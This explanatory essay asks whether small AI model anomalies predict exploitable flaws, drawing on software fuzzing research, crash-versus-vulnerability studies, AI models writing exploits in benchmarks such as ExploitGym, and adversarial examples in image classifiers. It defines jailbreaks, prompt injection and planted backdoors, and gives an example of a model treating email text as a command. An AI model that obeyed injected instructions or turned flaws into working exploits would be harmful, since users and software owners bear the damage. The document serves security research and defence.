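# Do Small Misbehaviours in AI Models Predict Exploitable Failures?

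## What it means for a small failure to predict a serious one

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often go wrong in small ways. A model replies in Spanish to a question in English, or leaves a bracket out of a data file, and the user tries again. Here, an *anomaly* means a small and apparently harmless departure from the behaviour people expect.

A software crash often does no harm beyond losing someone's unsaved work, but security engineers investigate it anyway because the mistake behind it may also let an attacker take over the machine. Nobody can investigate every odd reply from an AI system with millions of users, so it matters whether anomalies in AI models deserve the same suspicion. The answer depends on what "predict" means, and the word covers at least three different claims.

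### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In a simplified account from Bryn Mawr College teaching slides (2025), the model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

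A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives each token w a score s(w), the probability of drawing w at temperature T is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low T concentrates the draw on the favourites, and a high T gives long shots a better chance. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the choice of drawing method with the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the likeliest token leads to a sentence about the capital of France. Drawing from the full distribution can lead to "accordion Tuesday gravel". Many systems therefore draw only from the likelier tokens.

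So some nonsense comes from random sampling alone. The same randomness can make a model answer a query well many times and badly once. The *elicitation probability* of an unwanted behaviour is the chance that a single sampled answer to a fixed query shows it. If that chance is one in 10,000, a tester who asks 100 times will almost certainly see no failures, while 100,000 users who each ask once will see about ten in total.

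### Refusals and the ways round them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that deep learning models learn their tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes these later stages as a way to curb harmful tendencies that the model picked up in the first stage.

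This safety training teaches the model, among other things, to refuse requests that its developer's rules exclude. Training makes refusals likely for some requests and unlikely for others, but the boundary is never quite where the developer wanted it, so the model can make two kinds of *refusal error*. In over-refusal, it declines a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a stuck computer process. In under-refusal, it answers a request that the rules say to refuse.

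A *jailbreak* is an input, written by the system's own user, that gets a model to produce what it was safety-trained to refuse. *Prompt injection* instead exploits the model's lack of separate channels for data and commands. An application typically joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and sometimes a web page into one stretch of text. NIST compares this with SQL injection, in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. This is more serious when the model can send email or run code.

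### Bugs, vulnerabilities and fuzzing

A *bug* is any mistake that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that someone could use to break a system's security or safety rules, and an *exploit* is a working use of one. In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan argue that vulnerabilities differ from ordinary bugs in kind, not just in severity. An ordinary bug is wrong or missing functionality, whereas a vulnerability often consists of too much functionality. For example, a permissions setting that is far too open works well for most users and produces no symptom, but an attacker can take advantage of it.

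A *crash* is an abrupt stop, when a program can no longer continue or the operating system halts it. Engineers provoke crashes by *fuzzing*, which means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs and watching for failures. The inputs need not be random. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzz inputs as those drawn from a range that extends beyond what the program expects. The rule or program that decides which runs count as failures is called the *oracle*. The earliest fuzzers used the simplest oracle, which checks only whether the program crashed.

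*SoK* (2026), a survey of fuzzing for computer hardware, treats each failure an oracle reports as only a potential failure until someone has reproduced and validated it. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out that a single bug can make many inputs crash a program. For example, if a program reserves too little memory for its input, every input above a certain length will crash it. Other crashes come from the testing equipment itself. *Orion* (2025), which describes a system for automating fuzzing, gives both problems as reasons why raw crash reports overwhelm developers. *Triage* means sorting such reports by severity and deciding which to investigate or fix. It normally includes merging duplicates and cutting each failing input down to the part that causes the failure.

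### Why a crash worries engineers

*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, by the security researcher Thomas Dullien, gives a careful account of what a crash reveals. Dullien starts with the ideal machine the programmer meant to build, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A real computer has far more states than that design needs. Some represent states of the design, and the computer passes through others briefly as it moves from one intended state to the next. Dullien calls the rest *weird states*, and a bug has occurred when the computer enters one.

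The program may keep running from there, with its ordinary instructions working on memory contents they were never written to handle. Every further input then moves the computer to another state that nobody planned. An attacker who picks those inputs carefully is in effect programming an accidental computer, called the *weird machine*. In this account, an exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the original design's security properties.

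In the strongest form of the crash analogy, a crash shows that the program entered a state its developers did not intend. The input that caused it was probably crude, and the program halted harmlessly. But the crash proves that an input can push the program outside its design, and someone with more skill and patience may be able to use the same flaw to control what the program does.

Software makers act on this reasoning. Mozilla's advisory for a June 2026 Firefox update rated a group of memory bugs as high impact (Mozilla, 2026). Some of the bugs had shown evidence of memory corruption, and Mozilla presumed that "with enough effort" an attacker could have used some of them to run their own code. The rating rested on that presumption, and the advisory gave no working exploit.

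Even in software, it is only a presumption that a malfunction can be exploited. Dullien says that not every malfunction has security implications, and illustrates this with a toy server that stores secrets behind passwords. One version keeps them in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next, and an attacker who can flip a single bit of memory can steal a secret. Another version uses a plain array, and Dullien proves that the same attacker gains no significant advantage there. Whether the corrupted memory was exploitable depended on the surrounding program. But in all the expert mistakes Dullien lists, much of the field was sure that a flaw could not be exploited until somebody exploited it. Given that record, it makes sense to assume that a flaw is exploitable, though the record doesn't show how often this is true. Tools that rank crashes by exploitability have existed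 for years, but Manès and colleagues found that nobody had systematically evaluated whether the rankings were correct.

### What carries over to language models

The analogy is weaker for AI. Calling a state unintended requires knowing what was intended, and a language model has no design that lists its proper outputs. Worse, when a model produces "accordion Tuesday gravel", the computer has computed probabilities and drawn from them as its programmers intended, so it has not entered an unintended state in Dullien's sense. A single strange sentence may therefore show only that the model gives unlikely outputs some probability. A strange sentence that recurs for one kind of input, far more often than for similar inputs, is better evidence of a flaw.

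AI models also have no equivalent of the software crash, which is an easy way to tell that a test has failed. As *SoK* observes of hardware, an oracle (a check for failure) catches only failures that are observable and that someone thought to check for. How hard an anomaly is to catch depends on its kind, and three kinds recur in the evidence.

*Odd outputs* are replies that make no sense for the request: sudden gibberish, endless repetition, a switch of language. One known source is the *glitch token*, a vocabulary entry that a model handles wrongly, usually because it was rare in training. People notice odd outputs easily, but it is hard to define them precisely enough for a program to detect. *Format breaks* are failures to keep to a required structure, such as a data file that another program cannot read. They are very easy to detect automatically, since the other program will report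 an error. Detecting *refusal errors* takes a judge who knows the developer's rules and can recognise a politely worded refusal. These errors are also the closest of the three to a security problem. An under-refusal, where the model answers a request it should refuse, already breaks a safety rule, if only a minor one, so it may take little more to turn it into an exploit.

### Three meanings of "precursor"

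A *precursor* is an earlier, milder event whose occurrence raises the probability of a serious failure. This definition doesn't specify why the probability rises, but the reason determines both how to respond to an anomaly and what would count as proof that it predicts a serious failure.

The anomaly may be the *same flaw* in a mild form. For example, a model asked to summarise an email containing the line "please reply by Friday" might draft a reply instead. No attacker is involved, but the model has treated data as a command, which is all that prompt injection requires. The 2023 discovery that prompting ChatGPT with a repeated word could make it reveal training data also began with odd replies. To show that two failures share a flaw, a researcher has to start from the anomaly, vary the input until the serious failure appears, and show that the same mechanism caused both. Repairing that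 mechanism should then remove both failures. Software engineers can often test this by changing a few lines of code, but it is harder with a model, because retraining changes many things at once, and two problems may disappear together even if they had different causes. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by planting a flaw themselves, so that they already know the cause. They often plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

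The anomaly and the serious flaw may also be separate problems with a *shared cause*. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. A model might make grammatical slips in such a language and also fail to refuse dangerous requests there, because few of its safety examples were in that language. Correcting the grammar would not fix the refusals, but the slips are still a useful sign of where the model had too little training. To show that the cause is shared, researchers have to change it. If they add or remove training data in the language, both failure rates should change.

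Finally, the two may be *only correlated*, meaning that they occur in the same places but nobody has shown why. A popular product will collect more reports of both gibberish and jailbreaks than an obscure one because more people use it. To show that a correlation is useful, researchers need counts of both kinds of failure across many models, topics or pieces of code, adjusted for size and use. They also need to test the pattern on cases not used to find it. Even a real link may be weak, as Camilo and colleagues found for bugs and vulnerabilities in the Chromium browser.

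These claims support different actions. If anomalies are mild forms of serious flaws, each one is worth investigating fully. If anomalies and serious flaws share a cause, it makes sense to look for that cause, since patching only the anomaly may remove the warning and leave the danger. If the two are merely correlated, a team can use anomalies to decide where to test next but not what to repair, and the correlation may weaken in the next version of the model.

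### Base rate, precision and recall

If some anomalies are precursors of serious failures, whether they are worth investigating depends mostly on three quantities. The *base rate* is the share of all anomalies that trace to an exploitable flaw. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are serious. *Recall* is the share of serious cases that were flagged.

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 anomaly reports, 50 of which each trace to a different exploitable flaw. The base rate is 0.5%. A filter catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950.

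| | Exploitable flaw | No exploitable flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The filter catches 40 of the 50 flaws and misses ten, so its recall is 80%. Of the 538 reports it flags, 40 point to real flaws, so its precision is about 7% and more than nine in ten alarms are false. That precision is still roughly fifteen times the base rate. With the filter, staff read about 13 reports for every flaw they find, compared with 200 without it.

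Precision depends mostly on the base rate, which the filter does not affect. With the same filter, precision rises to about 46% if 500 of the 10,000 reports are serious, and falls below 1% if only five are. Knowing that a filter "catches 80% of serious cases" is therefore little help in deciding whether to use it.

The example also overstates the share of flaws the filter finds, because it counts only flaws that produced a report. Suppose the same model has another 200 exploitable flaws that never cause an anomaly, like the permissions setting that works well for everyone. The filter then finds 40 flaws out of 250, or 16%. Precision stays at 7% and the company's table doesn't change, because anomaly reports contain no information about how many flaws never caused one.

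## How well crashes and bugs predict vulnerabilities in software

Software is a natural place to test the crash analogy because engineers have recorded both small and serious failures for decades. The link between the two looks weak in some studies and strong in others, depending mainly on what the researchers counted.

### The origin of fuzzing

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace fuzzing to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a dial-up phone line. Rain had made the line noisy, and stray characters kept appearing among the ones he typed. He was surprised that these characters crashed programs, especially basic tools of the Unix operating system that people used every day. Systematic testing became a class project at the University of Wisconsin in autumn 1988.

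The team's program, fuzz, generated random characters, and scripts fed these to 88 utilities. The team counted a program as failing only if it crashed or hung, regardless of what it printed. On each of the six systems they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed.

One of the crashes that Miller and colleagues found came from the same programming practice that had opened a security hole for the Internet worm of 1988, and they thought that other bugs "might indicate future security holes". Unix programmers had known about such crashes for years. On a Unix history mailing list, McVoy (2022) quotes Douglas McIlroy, an early Unix developer, recalling that Dennis Ritchie, one of the system's creators, once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a central directory. Many crashed, and "nobody was moved to fix the offenders". In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski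 and colleagues found that the utilities had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at significant rates.

### From a crash to a severity rating

Google now runs tests like these continuously on more than 1,000 open-source projects through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. According to *ARVO* (2026), OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each program when its developers change it, fuzzes the new version, reports any crashes and later checks whether the developers have fixed them. It builds the programs with *sanitizers*, added checks that detect memory mistakes. A program may otherwise corrupt its own memory and keep running with no visible error, so a sanitizer makes it crash as soon as it detects the mistake.

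The next step is to merge duplicate crashes. The most useful clue is the *stack trace*, a list of the functions that were running when the program stopped, since crashes with similar traces often come from the same bug. Each bug is then rated for severity. Park, Kim and Son (2019) explain in *An Empirical Study of Prioritizing JavaScript Engine Crashes via Machine Learning* that Google's fuzzing software rates severity by the kind of memory error the sanitizer reports. When outsiders report browser bugs, the browser maker's own experts decide, and a misleading label from the person who found the bug can delay them. Two Chrome bugs were reported as ordinary bugs, and nobody realised they were security problems for ten months in one case and five in the other.

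Defenders can usually skip the last step, writing an exploit, because they can fix a bug without proving it is dangerous. They may soon skip much of the severity judgement too, because the danger of a crash matters less if the report comes with a tested repair. In July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google would attach AI-written repairs to OSS-Fuzz reports of memory flaws in C and C++ programs.

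Roughly one problem in five that OSS-Fuzz finds gets a security label. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page lists over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs that the service had helped to find and fix by May 2025. Vulnerabilities make up 21% of the total, or 26% if the 50,000 already includes them. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) covers 72,660 reports from the service's tracker, of which developers had fixed 56,173. The rest included reports that were still open and some that nobody could reproduce.

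A separate sample, from Firefox, gave a similar result. In early 2026 Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to search the browser's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. All 112 described real bugs, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The search found 22 vulnerabilities, about one for every five reports, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

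These base rates are high compared with the 0.5% in the earlier invented example. But a security label is a judgement about the type of error, and nobody has shown that an attacker could exploit every one of these flaws. A crash may often be the worst that can happen. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) cites an analysis of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs, 52% of which mainly harmed availability, meaning that the program crashed, stalled or ran out of memory.

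### Ordinary bugs in Chromium

Most bugs don't cause crashes. Camilo and colleagues studied whether bugs in general foreshadow vulnerabilities, using six years of records from Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. The records included 374,686 bug tracker entries, some of which were feature requests or routine tasks rather than bugs, and 703 vulnerabilities discovered after release. For each source file in five releases about a year apart, they counted the bugs from the year before the release that had led developers to change the file. They then checked whether developers changed the file to fix a vulnerability reported in the year after the release.

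Files with more bugs were more likely to have vulnerabilities later. The difference was statistically significant in all five releases, but small. In the January 2010 release, where the link was strongest, the average vulnerable file had more bugs than about 77% of the files with no known vulnerability. In the February 2012 release, the figure was 61%. A figure of 50% would mean there was no link.

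A long file has more room for both bugs and vulnerabilities, so the team also had to account for length. They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements at once:

P(vulnerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Here each x is a measurement, such as the file's length or its number of bugs, and the program chooses the weights b to fit the data. Camilo and colleagues started with a model that contained only length, then added one group of bugs at a time and checked whether the fit improved. Length alone explained between 3% and 8% of the variation, by a measure similar to the R² of ordinary regression. Adding the count of all bugs raised this share from 4% to 7% in the earliest release and made almost no difference in the other four.

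One group, especially relevant to the crash analogy, combined bugs labelled as crashes with compatibility problems and regressions, which are features that used to work and then broke. The team fitted each model on one release and used it to predict the vulnerable files in the next. They scored each model by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable file above a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing scores 50%. Models that used length alone scored between 66% and 71%. Adding the group that contained crashes lowered the score slightly in all four tests.

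Earlier security bugs were more useful. In the last test, they raised the score from 66.5% to 75.3%, and the model flagged about half of the vulnerable files. Only 6% of the files it flagged were vulnerable, but that was about five times the base rate, since barely 1% of the files in the study had a known vulnerability by 2014.

Camilo and colleagues also considered a security audit with time to inspect only 20 files. The 20 files with the most bugs per line would have contained at most 1.4% of the vulnerabilities, while the best possible choice of 20 would have contained 12% on average. Larger selections did better. In the 2011 release, the buggiest 30% of files held 60% of the vulnerabilities, twice as many as a random selection would have held.

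In each of the five releases in the study, none of the 20 files with the most bugs per line were among the 20 with the most vulnerabilities per line. This rules out a very strong link between bugs and vulnerabilities, but it is consistent with a weak link or none. Each release had between about 2,300 and 8,500 files in the analysis, so two unrelated lists of 20 would be expected to share less than one file in total across all five releases. The regressions are better evidence that the link is real but weak.

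### Crashes as a map of exposed code

An attacker can only use a flaw in code that outside data can reach. Security engineers call this code the system's *attack surface*, and mapping it by hand takes experts a long time. In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues (2015) used crash data instead, reasoning that if a user's actions crashed a program, users must be able to reach the code in the stack trace. They collected traces from Windows 8 and listed every binary, or compiled program file, that appeared in at least one.

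Crashes on customers' machines involved 48.4% of the binaries, and these binaries contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. A binary that had appeared in a crash held, on average, nearly 20 times as many known vulnerabilities as one that had not. The gain is smaller for someone deciding where to look. Searching only the binaries that had appeared in crashes cuts the number to search by about half, and those binaries have only about twice as many known vulnerabilities on average as the system as a whole.

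Results varied widely with the source of the crash. User-mode crashes happen in ordinary applications, and kernel crashes in the core of the operating system.

| Source of crashes | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities relative to a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| User mode | 40.2% | 66.7% | 1.7 times |
| Kernel | 7.1% | 40.6% | 5.7 times |
| Microsoft's own fuzzing | 0.9% | 14.9% | 17 times |

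The published shares of 40.2% and 7.1% cannot combine to 48.4%, but the differences between the rows are far too large for this to affect the comparison. Fuzzing looks like the best guide by a wide margin, but it covered only 32 binaries, and Microsoft had presumably chosen to fuzz parts it already considered exposed.

In *BP*, Theisen, Sohn and colleagues applied the method to Firefox, this time with individual source files. They used 1,141,519 crash reports to list files that had appeared in a crash, and the list included 85.3% of the 271 files with a known vulnerability. In an earlier Firefox trial that they describe, a random tenth of the crash reports worked almost as well as the full set. But files on the list had no more than their share of the severe vulnerabilities. Memory corruption ought to be the easiest kind to spot because it often causes crashes, but it was among the hardest,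 with only two of seven cases in code that had crashed. Seven is a small number, and the researchers wondered whether this result was noise.

Neither study used crashes to predict later vulnerabilities. Most of the Firefox vulnerabilities came from security advisories published in 2016, and the crashes came from versions released in late 2017. The results show that crashes and vulnerabilities occur in the same places, but not that the crashes came first. When Theisen and colleagues used the Windows map to narrow a prediction model's search, the share of vulnerable binaries that the model found rose only from 7% to 10%.

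### Telling security crashes from the rest

Park and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a program can tell from a single crash if a security bug caused it. They studied JavaScript engines, the parts of a browser that run the programs inside web pages. They used public records to collect 165 bugs that the browser makers had treated as security problems and 174 that they had not. They then rebuilt old versions of the engines to trigger each bug again. This took three graduate students nine months and produced 766 crashes.

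They trained a classifier on details that a computer saves automatically when a program crashes, such as the stack trace and the instruction that failed. They trained on older crashes and tested on newer ones, as a browser maker would have to. The classifier's AUC was 0.85 for Microsoft's engine, 0.89 for Google's and 0.93 for Mozilla's. The most informative details included the names of the functions involved, so to some extent the classifier had learned which parts of each engine are dangerous, similar to what the Windows map showed.

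The study also tested two existing tools, which partly filled a gap that Manès and colleagues had noted a year earlier. The first, Exploitable, flagged 95% of the security crashes it classified, but only because it labelled nearly everything dangerous, including 85% of the crashes that had nothing to do with security. Its precision was 48% in a sample where nearly half the crashes were security-related, so its warnings were barely better than picking at random. The second, a widely used sanitizer, gave a clear result for only 68 of 446 crashes. Sanitizers are very good at detecting memory errors, but that doesn't mean they can measure how serious those errors are.

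The new classifier's precision was much higher, between 84% and 95%, but this too depends on the sample being split evenly between security crashes and other crashes. For Google's engine, it caught 90% of security crashes at 89% precision, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the non-security crashes. If only one crash in five were a security problem, as in the OSS-Fuzz totals, its precision would be about 67%. If one in 20 were, it would be about 30%.

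### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that a crash is better evidence of a security problem than most other bugs, such as a misplaced button. It can't be the whole explanation, because Camilo and colleagues also tested bugs labelled as crashes and found that they hardly helped predict vulnerabilities.

A more important difference is that the researchers asked about different flaws. Park and colleagues asked about the flaw that had caused a given crash. In terms of the three meanings of "precursor", their JavaScript study tested whether a crash is a mild form of the vulnerability itself. The Chromium study looked for a shared cause or a mere correlation, because once developers have fixed a crash, the flaw behind it is gone and the crash can only be evidence of other flaws in the same file. The Windows and Firefox studies also looked for other flaws nearby. Theisen and colleagues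 explicitly assume that code which has crashed probably has further, separate faults in how it handles data.

The Windows figures look much stronger than the Chromium ones, but they are for predicting vulnerable binaries, which is much easier than predicting vulnerable files because a binary can contain hundreds of files. Large, heavily used binaries also probably have more crashes and more vulnerabilities even if the two are unrelated, and the headline figures are not adjusted for size or use. In Chromium, bug counts added very little once the researchers had accounted for file length, and the link between crashes and vulnerabilities in Windows might shrink in the same way.

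If developers count a language model's odd replies by topic or language to decide where to test for security problems, they should expect modest results, as in the Chromium study. Tracing one repeatable anomaly to its cause is closer to the JavaScript work and more promising. The comparison is limited, though, because Park's group had hundreds of past expert verdicts to learn from, and a crashed program leaves a file that records where it failed.

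### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers are known to have used only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities on public record. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a study for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and was 1.9% in early 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

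The 1.4% is not the share of flaws that attackers eventually use, because many of the 495 were published in earlier years and attackers may still exploit the newest ones. The figure has fallen mainly because people are finding many more flaws. The number of newly published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones rose by 10%. AI is behind some of this growth. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable successor to Opus 4.6, to find 271 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, as The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose* reports. Microsoft's monthly update fixed 206 flaws in June 2026 and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop (2026).

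So far, attackers have used flaws that AI helped to find about as often as other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and developers access to Mythos Preview for defence, had reported 23,019 findings. Of these, 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and attackers had used one. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. He may be right, but these numbers only weakly support his conclusion, because attackers have had little chance to use unpublished findings.

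Even a published exploit often goes unused. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploit code for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025, although some of that code did not work. Of the 884 vulnerabilities the firm added to its list of those used in real attacks, only about 420 had 2025 identification numbers. Attackers need only one way in, and they favour popular targets. In early 2026, a third of newly exploited flaws were in software for managing websites. So the 1.4% depends on what attackers choose to do as well as on which flaws they could exploit.

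### Exploitation depends on the attacker's skill

Exploiting a flaw also requires an attacker with enough skill. Researchers used to have trouble separating the attacker's skill from how hard the flaw is to exploit. They can now give the same flaws to AI models of different ability and count how many each model exploits.

After searching Firefox for flaws, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for the ones it had found. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits, and both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had repeated the experiment and produced working exploits 181 times, so the flaws were more exploitable than the first result suggested. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts and may include several exploits for the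 same flaw.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap on two university-led tests. ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws from widely used software. For each flaw, the model gets an input that triggers it and two hours to take control of the program. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Google's JavaScript engine and awards its top score for complete control of the engine.

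| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws, repeated attempts | 2 exploits | 181 exploits |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |

Every model in ExploitBench could trigger the flaws, but they differed in what they could do next. *CyberBinGym* (2026) found the same pattern with AI agents from several companies, which had to work from compiled programs without the source code. The agents triggered the flaw in most tasks, but OpenAI's Codex produced working exploits in 20% of tasks, Claude in 6% and the Chinese model Kimi in none. In one case all three produced the same kind of crash from the same flaw but differed in how much control they could gain from it, so the crash alone could not have shown which of them would get further.

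The rate at which crashes become exploits is not fixed. It depends on the flaws, the attacker and the defences, and a verdict of "not exploitable" may only mean that no sufficiently skilled attacker has tried. Even for the strongest model, most crashes did not lead to an exploit. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 7,000 entry points into OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause at each entry point on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second step once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the lowest two steps, a handful on the next two and ten that gave it full control.

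A crash can also lead an attacker to a different flaw from the one that caused it. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview broke into 226 programs, 69 of them without using the flaw it had been given. Opus 4.6 broke into 36, 21 of them without using the given flaw. So even if a defender proves that one crash is harmless, an attacker may still be able to break into the program.

Changes to the surrounding code can make an existing bug more serious. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on, that dates back to a coding mistake from 2003. Carlini and colleagues explain that the mistake became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. They doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working exploit. FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet no fuzzer found the flaw in the 16 years after the 2010 change,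 so there was no crash report to investigate.

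## Why errors on random noise imply nearby adversarial errors in image classifiers

The clearest argument that small failures imply exploitable ones is a mathematical one about image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "frog". Random speckle can make a classifier return "deer" instead, an apparently harmless mistake. An attacker can cause the same mistake on purpose with a change too small for people to notice, and researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both mistakes come from the same flaw. For the simplest classifiers, the rate of mistakes on random speckle determines exactly how small the attacker's change can be.

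### The error set

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. These numbers work as coordinates, so each picture is a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and the distance between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their points.

The *error set*, E, contains every point that the classifier labels wrongly. Ford and colleagues use it to define two kinds of robustness:

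- *Corruption robustness* is the probability that a randomly corrupted picture falls outside E.
- *Adversarial robustness* is the probability that an uncorrupted picture lies farther than some chosen distance ε from the nearest point of E.

Testing with random noise estimates how much of the space around an image lies in E, the set of images the classifier gets wrong, while an attacker looks for the point in E closest to that image. Ford and colleagues assume throughout that the change to the image doesn't alter its correct label, so a picture of a frog with noise added should still be classified as a frog.

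### From an error rate to a distance

The argument uses *Gaussian* noise, which shifts each of the picture's numbers by its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

A linear classifier has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers, so its error set is a *half-space*, meaning everything on the far side of that boundary. Let d be the distance from the clean picture to the boundary. Gaussian noise pushes the picture in thousands of directions at once, but the classifier makes a mistake exactly when the push straight towards the boundary exceeds d. This push follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are, because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction.

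Write Φ(t) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean zero, standard deviation one) falls below t. The error rate μ is then

μ = Φ(−d/σ),

and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative for error rates below one half, so d comes out positive.

Ford and colleagues work through a case with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy picture is about σ√n away in n dimensions, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change less than a twentieth the size of the random one. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by about 0.004, roughly one step on a 256-step scale.

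The result depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a typical noisy picture would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the noise goes in directions that don't affect the answer.

According to the formula, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error, to about 0.48. A tester who tries 1,000 noisy copies of a picture and sees no mistakes has therefore learned very little about whether an attacker could succeed.

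### What holds for any classifier

The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* applies to modern neural network classifiers even though their boundaries can curve in complicated ways. If Gaussian noise hits the error set with probability μ, where μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this value when the error set is a half-space, so a flat boundary gives the largest median distance possible for a given error rate in noise.

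The theorem holds for every classifier, whatever its design or training. But it limits the distance from *noisy* pictures to the nearest error, and an attacker usually starts from a clean picture. Suppose a classifier labels one CIFAR-10 picture correctly until the total change exceeds 5.71, and wrongly beyond that. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond 5.71. A typical noisy copy is within about 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is 5.71 away from any error and therefore quite safe. The theorem does not rule out such a classifier, so experiments are needed to show whether real ones resemble it.

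The same formula can also give a guarantee for the clean picture if a vote replaces the classifier's single answer. *Randomized smoothing*, described in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If 99% of all possible noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would get the same label, no change to the picture smaller than 0.23 can alter the result. The guarantee covers only the vote, so an attacker may still fool the original classifier with a smaller change.

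### What the experiments found

Ford and colleagues tested five neural networks. Three classified images from CIFAR-10. One of these had ordinary training, one had also trained on noisy images, and one had *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. The other two classified images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and one had ordinary training while the other had noise training.

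For each test picture, the team found the noise level at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly nudges the picture in the direction that most increases the model's error. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the distance given by the half-space formula, even though none of these networks is linear. The search can miss the closest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

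For example, one ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The noise had moved these copies by about 31.4. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. So although the formula worked well for poodle errors, their frequency did not indicate that a different error was much closer.

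The team also drew flat slices through the space of pictures. In the examples they highlight, the random error and the attacker's error lay in the same connected region of E. This is good evidence for the "same flaw" meaning of precursor, although other slices showed more complicated shapes.

The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, whose errors were farther from the clean images than its error rate in noise implied. The relation failed more seriously for an adversarially trained model that read handwritten digits from MNIST. That model resisted small attacks, but in strong Gaussian noise it got only 78.2% of digits right, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help with large ones.

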